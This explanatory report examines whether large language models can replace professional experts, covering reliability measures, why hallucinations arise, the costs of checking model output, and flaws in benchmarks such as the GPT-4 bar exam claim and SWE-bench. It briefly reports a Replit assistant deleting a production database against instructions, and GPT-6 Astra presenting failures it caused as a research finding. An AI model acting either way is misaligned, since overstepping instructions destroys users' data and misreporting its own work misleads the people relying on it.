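# Can Large Language Models Replace Human Experts? The Evidence, and the Record of Claims About Their Reliability

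## What replacing an expert means and how reliability is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text a fragment at a time by choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. They then train it further on examples and feedback so that it answers questions and follows instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT made such models familiar to the public in late 2022. Since then, people have argued about how much of the work of doctors, lawyers, consultants, programmers and scientists the models can take over, and whether public claims about their reliability have held up.

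By itself, a model only returns text. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model can then write commands, for instance to search the web or run a program. The scaffold executes each command and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next step. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) can fill in forms, update customer records, and install and test software this way. An agent can catch some of its own mistakes by running the code it wrote or reopening a source. The mistakes it misses can do more harm, because they are now actions rather than text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions.

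Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the leading public models as of December 2026, and they are far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. Models have also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick had Fable 5.2 rebuild a famously hard 1941 literature course as a website, found no major errors, and estimated that the work would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect this. METR's tests also suggest that judgement is a weakness, since its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated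 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Task, job and responsibility

"AI can replace lawyers" may mean that a model can do a task that lawyers do, such as summarising a contract. It may mean that a model can do the whole job, which includes all of a lawyer's tasks and deciding which ones a case needs. Or it may mean that a model can take responsibility for the result, so that no person or firm has to. People often cite evidence that a model can do a task as if it showed that the model can also do the job or take the responsibility.

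A lawyer's week shows how far apart these claims are. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, sorted the hours that law firms billed to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015 into thirteen kinds of work. The figures below show each kind's share at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, converted into a week of 40 billed hours.

| Kind of work | Share of billed time | Hours in a 40-hour week |
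|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 11.4 |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | 5.6 |
| Legal writing | 11.4% | 4.6 |
| Advising clients | 9.3% | 3.7 |
| Fact investigation | 9.2% | 3.7 |
| Other communications | 8.8% | 3.5 |
| Document drafting | 5.0% | 2.0 |
| Document review | 4.1% | 1.6 |
| Case administration | 3.7% | 1.5 |
| Negotiation | 3.0% | 1.2 |
| Due diligence | 2.0% | 0.8 |
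| Legal research | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| Document management | 0.4% | 0.2 |

The figures are rough, because they leave out lawyers who practise alone, about two fifths of the American profession, and probably understate research, which clients dislike paying for and billing lawyers may enter under another heading. But they are good enough to illustrate how a model that cannot do a whole job can still reduce the number of people who hold it. If a model did all the analysis, writing, drafting, review, due diligence, research and document management to a good lawyer's standard, it would take over about 21 of the 40 hours. Some 18 hours of court work, clients, negotiation, fact-finding and other communication would remain, plus the administration. Two lawyers' remaining work would then fit into one lawyer's week, so if checking the model's output took no time, a firm with a fixed amount of work could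 manage with half as many lawyers.

Lists of tasks also leave out diagnosis, which is roughly finding out what the client's problem is. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) starts from the sociologist Andrew Abbott's account of professional work as diagnosis, inference (reasoning about the problem) and treatment (acting on it). A person has often already done the diagnosis before making a request to a model.

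Performance can also vary widely within one occupation. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's internal figures from November 2026. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time on checks of training runs and 46% of the time on multi-hour research tasks, but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the running of finished models. An average would hide these differences. In an earlier and more sceptical piece, *Will Large Language Models Really Change How Work Is Done?*, Cappelli, Tambe and Yakubovich objected that language models had not yet been shown to do all the tasks in any given knowledge job. The models have changed a great deal since, but whether they can do all of a job's tasks is still the right test for a claim about jobs.

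Law and institutions determine who is responsible for a piece of work, however well a model scores on tests. A lawyer who signs a brief is answerable for it to the court and the client, even if a model wrote the draft. In a 2024 ruling that Rabanser and colleagues cite, a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that companies remain liable for the information their chatbots give. A company can release a model's work unchecked, but it then bears the consequences. AI developers similarly divide work from responsibility in their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

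Substitution means that a model does a piece of work and no expert does or redoes it. Augmentation means that an expert does the work with a model's help and stays answerable for it. The distinction applies to each piece of work, so one office can have both. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. They dropped one basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, while its staff still do or repair the rest.

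A person and a model working on the same decision form a human-AI team. Such a team risks over-reliance, in which the person accepts a wrong output that their own judgement or a check would have caught. A model used for augmentation can still be weaker than one used for substitution, because a person can catch its errors before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unfit to work alone.

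### Why an average does not settle reliability

Suppose two clerks at a law firm each calculate 100 settlement payments. The steady clerk sets every payment $100 too high. The erratic clerk gets 99 exactly right and sets one $10,000 too high. Each clerk's errors total $10,000, an average of $100 per payment.

The clerks tied under the previous scoring rule, but other rules separate them. If only an exact figure counts as correct, the steady clerk scores 0% and the erratic clerk 99%. If the firm tolerates errors of up to $100, the steady clerk scores 100% and the erratic clerk still scores 99%. The firm can't tell from any of these results whom it can leave unsupervised. Once somebody notices the steady clerk's error, the firm can correct it by subtracting $100 from every figure, but it has to check all 100 payments to find the erratic clerk's error.

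Reliability is how consistently a system meets the required standard over repeated tries and varied cases, as distinct from its average score. Error magnitude is how much harm or deviation a mistake causes, as distinct from how often mistakes occur. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) combines frequency and magnitude in a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

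Risk is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the average severity when it does. For the steady clerk that is 1 × $100, and for the erratic clerk 0.01 × $10,000. Both come to $100, so even though the formula includes severity, it can't distinguish the clerks unless both factors are shown. This matters in practice because, according to the survey, most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, which is the erratic clerk's pattern.

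Rabanser and colleagues borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to split reliability into four properties, which they measure separately from accuracy.

- **Consistency** is whether the same task gives the same outcome when the agent repeats it. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the overall figure is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves one half of its tasks and never solves the other half scores 1. An agent that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%.
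- **Robustness** is whether performance survives small changes, such as a tool that times out or a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The measure is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, with a ceiling of 1.
- **Predictability** is whether the system's stated confidence helps a user decide what to check. Part of it is calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right: answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. A system that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration and gives no hint of which answers are wrong.
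- **Safety**, in a narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how bad the breaches are. Each breach gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. On that scale a disaster counts only four times as much as a minor slip, whereas the erratic clerk's one error was a hundred times the size of each of the steady clerk's.

They keep safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

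Their experiment covered 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five runs of each task. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Calibration improved and rule-breaking fell, but the models remained inconsistent from run to run, and many still had trouble when a request was reworded. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and each benchmark used a single scaffold, so the numbers do not carry over to the models of December 2026, though the method does.

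A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. The term covers both minor errors, such as a made-up page number, and serious ones, such as a made-up court case. Hallucinations are most dangerous when a model is poorly calibrated, because its false statements then sound as confident as its true ones. The next section discusses their causes as part of the theory of how models learn.

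Many figures reported in the news are averages or midpoints. A rubric score is the share of listed requirements that a piece of work meets. In Epoch's test, Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra an average of 65%, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An error that large can ruin a report that meets most of its other requirements.

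METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it fits a curve of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. A model with a 50% horizon of one week therefore has even odds of completing a week-long task, which is impressive capability but poor reliability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

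### Over-claims, wrong forecasts and lies

An over-claim is a public statement about capability or reliability that is stronger than the evidence available when the speaker made it. It remains an over-claim even if it later comes true, as when a product matches its advertising two years after the advertisement appeared. A sceptic who declares, on equally weak evidence, that a task will always be out of reach also makes an over-claim.

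A forecast can be wrong without being an over-claim. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a prediction from 14 January 2026 of how far METR's 50% time horizon would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By 5 March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra had publicly called the software forecasts much too conservative. Cotra had stated the prediction's basis and range, and corrected it within two months.

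Calling a statement a lie is a more serious charge than calling it an over-claim. The speaker must have believed the statement was false and meant others to believe it, which usually takes internal messages or testimony to prove. An over-claim can be established from the statement, its date and the evidence available at the time.

It can be hard to tell whether a claim about professional standards is an over-claim. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. This result is in tension with OpenAI's heading, but the tasks came from one research group's work, not a whole industry's. Whether the heading is an over-claim depends on which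 outputs OpenAI meant and what evidence it had for them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why models make confident errors and whether better training could remove them, but not how often a particular model will err in a particular office. Exams are cheap to run and allow quick comparison between models, but they leave out the work of turning a problem into a question, which the examiner has already done. Tests in which experts grade professional work come closer to practice, because the model has to produce a deliverable, the finished product a client or employer asked for, and graders can compare it with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects.

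Researchers need randomised trials, which assign participants by chance to work with or without a model, to learn how the model affects the people who use it. Trials are slow, and a newer model has often replaced the one tested by the time the results appear. Research results, such as new proofs, show the best a model has achieved, sometimes after failed attempts that nobody reports. Errors in court filings and published reports show how much damage a mistake can do outside a test, but they don't give an error rate because nobody counts the filings that went through without trouble. Employer surveys and labour statistics record what firms and workers do, though hiring also depends on interest rates and the business cycle. Dated promises and predictions show how reliable the people who made them were, and it matters who stood to gain from being believed.

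## Why models make confident errors and what checking costs

### How training produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, leads the model to make false statements even if that text contains none. They argue that the usual way of grading models then makes these errors harder to remove. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI.

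Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a true-or-false quiz in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model takes the quiz by a simple rule: it marks a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

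Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the quiz it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text, not in the confidence it states to a user. The model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on the quiz, minus two corrections.

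For birthdays, both corrections are small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities. If the model got 20% of the quiz wrong and δ were 1%, at least 38.7% of its birthday statements would be false.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the quiz. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model marks it true only if it would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. When the model rejects a true statement, it has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model must put the missing probability on other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are false.

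Some facts are impossible to judge because they follow no pattern. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species, can expect the next bird to be a new species about 20% of the time. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact bound is

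err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of facts seen once, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with 99% probability. With a billion examples, the two middle terms take off only about one percentage point.

Models also make errors about facts that their training text repeats often. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It processes text in chunks rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning first, spelled the word out and gave the correct answer, 1. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of the argument published in *Nature*, suggests that a similar weakness may explain invented references, since publications are usually mentioned many times.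 The same may be true of the invented cases in court filings.

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to any question they couldn't answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer those.

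### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

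The *Nature* paper shows the effect with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last two columns below show its results rescored with a penalty for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
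| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would pick o4-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Developers use accuracy scores to choose their data, methods and models, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that these scores keep models hallucinating. This conclusion is less secure than their mathematics. The example shows that accuracy scores can favour a model that guesses, but nobody has shown how much less models would hallucinate if the leading tests changed their scoring.

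### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the *Nature* version has 3.) A model with probability c of being right then expects

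c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3

points from answering. That is +0.2 if c is 80%, zero if c is 75% and −0.6 if c is 60%, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%.

In the *Nature* experiment, run in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose. With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. One simple remedy was to have the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the question stated a penalty of 1. A developer would therefore have a reason to adopt the remedy under the new scoring but reject it under the old.

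Other tests have found an even weaker response. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions under penalties of 10 or more, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B predicted its errors very well, but the model gave that confidence too little weight when deciding whether to answer. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the stated threshold.

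A model may also abstain more for reasons unrelated to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. These models were far weaker than the current leaders, but the result suggests that a high abstention rate is not necessarily a sign of good judgement.

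Training can do better than instructions alone. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier attempt at such training had failed because it compared several answers to the same question and rescaled their rewards to a standard spread. If half the answers were right and half wrong, the right ones received +1 and the wrong ones −1 whether the penalty for an error was 1 point or 9, so a larger penalty did little to change what the model learned. The new method removed the rescaling and kept very large penalties from dominating the training. As the confidence target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a small model trained this way went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, although its accuracy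 was still below the 90% that the highest target required.

Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a commercial objection from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who thinks that the changes could raise costs sharply and that users might leave a chatbot that often admitted it did not know. The *Nature* paper also acknowledges that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would have to work out how much an error matters to the person asking.

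### Hallucination rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led with 33. By about 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. These scores probably understate the gain, since the October 2026 revision dropped questions that had become too easy. They predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

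The ranking depends heavily on the penalty for an error. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. If the penalty were 3 points per error instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out right answers. It is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in early November, 4%, and Carbon's was 11%. Fable 5.1's works out at about 69%, meaning that when it did not give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. A low rate does not make a model useful, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the scoreboard, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B,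 had the lowest rate, 1%.

None of these figures measures calibration, and a well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. The *Nature* paper points out that a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. The February 2026 experiment is the closest of the tests described here to a calibration check on leading models, and all four models in it were overconfident at the higher penalties.

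### Errors over many steps

A long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. If the steps are independent and any failure ruins the task, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 95% per step the figure is 0.6%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A difference of a few percentage points per step can therefore determine whether an agent usually completes a long task or almost never does.

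The effect shows up even over a few easy questions. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in families of four similar prompts. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was right every time. Four independent answers at 97% would all be right about 89% of the time, so multiplication alone would account for most of the drop. The best model, which Faisal (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reached 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, so the figures may be a poor guide to how an agent that works only with text would perform.

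Real agents often do better than multiplying their per-step success rates would predict, because they can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR's finding that recent models can finish week-long tasks about half the time only makes sense if something like this happens. If such a task takes 1,000 steps, a 50% success rate requires a fatal error rate of only about seven in 10,000 steps.

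An agent's errors are not independent. If they all fall on one kind of task, a user who knows which kind can rely on the agent for the rest. But one error can also cause others. If an agent misreads a request at the start, all its later steps may be wrong, and its own checks may pass because they rest on the same misreading. Some actions also destroy data rather than leave a flawed result to fix, as when Replit's assistant deleted a production database.

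### What checking costs

A firm does not need a model that is always right. It needs one whose work, including the checking and the mistakes, costs less than an expert's. Take a task that an expert does for $400. A model attempts it for $5 and an expert spends $100 worth of time on the review. If the reviewer rejects the result, an expert redoes the task for the full $400. With p as the share of work that passes review,

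expected cost = 105 + 400(1 − p)

This cost is below $400 whenever p is above 105/400, or about 26%. At p = 50% it is $305, and at 90% it is $145. A model that fails most of the time can still save money if a reviewer reliably catches its failures.

The right value for p is the share of finished work that a reviewer would accept, which can be much lower than a rubric score. Epoch's test is an extreme case, since the average score was 65% but none of the work was acceptable. If every rejection meant starting again, p would be 0 and the cost would be $505. In practice, an expert can often fix a draft for less than a new one would cost, which would lower that figure.

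Reviewers also miss things, and over-reliance makes them miss more. Suppose that reviewed work from the model contains a serious undetected error 2% more often than the expert's own work, and that each such error costs $20,000. That adds 0.02 × $20,000 = $400 to the expected cost of every task, which becomes

expected cost = 505 + 400(1 − p)

Even if every piece passed review, the firm would pay $505 for work the expert does for $400, so there is no longer a saving at any value of p.

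The table shows how the break-even point changes with the cost of review and the cost of undetected errors when the other prices stay the same.

| Cost of review | Extra undetected errors | Delegation pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | None | 4% |
| $100 | None | 26% |
| $300 | None | 76% |
| $100 | 2%, costing $1,000 each | 31% |
| $100 | 2%, costing $20,000 each | Never |

If an error costs $20,000, raising p from 80% to 90% saves $40 per task, while cutting the extra undetected errors from 2% to 1% saves $200 per task. A better average score may therefore matter less than a small reduction in rare, expensive mistakes. If an error costs $1,000, the same cut in undetected errors saves only $10 per task, and the firm should care more about p.

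Dropping the review altogether turns augmentation into substitution. The firm then saves $395 on each task but pays for every extra error. If an error costs $20,000, substitution saves money only if the model makes such errors less than about 2% more often than the expert. If an error costs $100, substitution saves money however often the model is wrong, since even a task with an error costs $105 in total, compared with $400 for the expert. Kalai's threshold follows the same reasoning, with points instead of dollars. If the expert would make no errors, an unchecked model should attempt a task where an error costs $20,000 only when its confidence is above 98%.

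A model that abstained when it would otherwise fail would also make review cheaper. If it produced acceptable work on 65% of tasks and abstained on the rest, nobody would have to review failed work, and the average cost would fall from $245 to $210.

The cost of checking depends on the kind of work as well as the model. A computer can check a formal proof, and a clerk can find out in a few minutes whether a cited case exists. But checking whether a contract review missed an important clause may require rereading the whole contract. If that takes the expert as long as doing the review from scratch, the firm pays $400 for the check plus $5 for the model. It then spends $5 more than it would have without the model, even if the model is always right.

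## Exam scores and question benchmarks

Exams became the first evidence for claims that models had expert ability, largely because they already existed. A licensing exam comes with questions, a marking scheme and a record of how thousands of people scored. A bar exam also carries authority because American states generally require lawyers to pass one, so people can easily mistake a model's pass for proof that it can do a lawyer's work.

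An employer can infer more from an exam pass when the candidate is a person than when it is a model. Bar examiners do not test whether candidates can hold a telephone conversation, remember last week's meeting or notice that a client is leaving something out. They can usually assume that anyone who has learned enough law to pass has these abilities, but a model can know the law without having them. Benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method that researchers write specifically to test models, have the same limitation.

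### The bar exam claim of March 2023

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of that figure. The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the writing. The exam's makers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for its own. The closest Martínez found to a source was a footnote by the researchers who ran the simulated exam, based on a percentile chart from an unnamed "recent exam administration". A chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

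February candidates are a weak comparison group, because most of them failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Martínez compared GPT-4's score with those of three stronger groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
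| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve around an average of 287.6, and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. On that curve, about 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and about 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 therefore beat 31 of every 69 who passed, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%.)

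The writing score is also less reliable than the multiple-choice score. Martínez ran GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions 50 times, and it averaged 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original 75.7%. For the writing, the original researchers departed from official practice in three ways. They did not use the official marking guidelines, but compared GPT-4's answers with good answers published by Maryland, and the marks those answers received are unknown. The graders were lawyers but did not report any training in marking bar exams. They also did not mark blind at first, whereas official graders begin by marking 30 sample essays blind until their marks agree.

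GPT-4 almost certainly did pass. With 158 points from multiple choice, it needed only 112 out of 200 for the writing to reach 270, and about 96% of first-timers do better than that. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers, so the improvement was real too. The "top 10%" was an over-claim, since OpenAI gave no source for it and described its percentiles as conservative. The researchers who ran the simulated exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

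### Four ways a score can mislead

**Test items in the training data.** A model may have seen the answers before the test, a problem known as contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its fix. But the human fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall some of the solutions. Gemini needed only a task's identification number to reproduce details of the problem and its fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting named "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its reasoning.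 OpenAI did not show how many points such recall added to the models' scores. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

**Errors in the answer key.** OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), often because the tests rejected correct solutions. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82, it could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation.

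Errors in a benchmark's answer key often lower scores, unlike contamination, which raises them. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch found many of the errors with an AI-assisted review. According to Epoch announcements collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar.

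**A favourable test setup.** Martínez found that replacing a bare instruction with a detailed prompt that included sample answers raised GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice questions from 70.9% to 79.5%. That increase would have moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers on that half of the exam.

ARC-AGI-3 shows an even larger effect. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, introduced it as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher for using fewer actions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses two setups. In the standard one, all models have the same minimal interface and carry forward only the notes they save. In the adapted one, a model can also use its developer's memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. Faisal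 (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. The setup can also reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results*, which give one figure per model, list it at 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued over the setup in July 2026. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, where the software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model, and ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs a common setup. Each is right about a different use of the score. A firm would normally leave the memory features on, so the adapted score is a better guide to the results it would get, while the standard score is better for comparing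 models under equal conditions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it published a misleading table that put Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which was still about eight times the older model's score.

A FrontierMath problem can take a specialist hours or days, but its answer must be one a computer can check against the key, often a single number. The benchmark therefore can't give credit for a good proof or a useful new concept. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that its author, who had helped select competition problems with numerical answers, found it surprisingly hard to make such problems as creative as those that ask for proofs.

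Mathematicians can get around this by having models write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 unsolved problems to settle in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, although it had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level. Much of the gap must come from difficulty, since nobody had solved the 68 problems before, and settling any of them is impressive. But the Tier 4 score alone would have been a poor guide to the result. Legal strategies and consultants' recommendations have no equivalent of Lean, so a benchmark for such work has to either leave out much of what clients pay for or use expert graders, as OpenAI's GDPval does.

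### Low scores have misled people too

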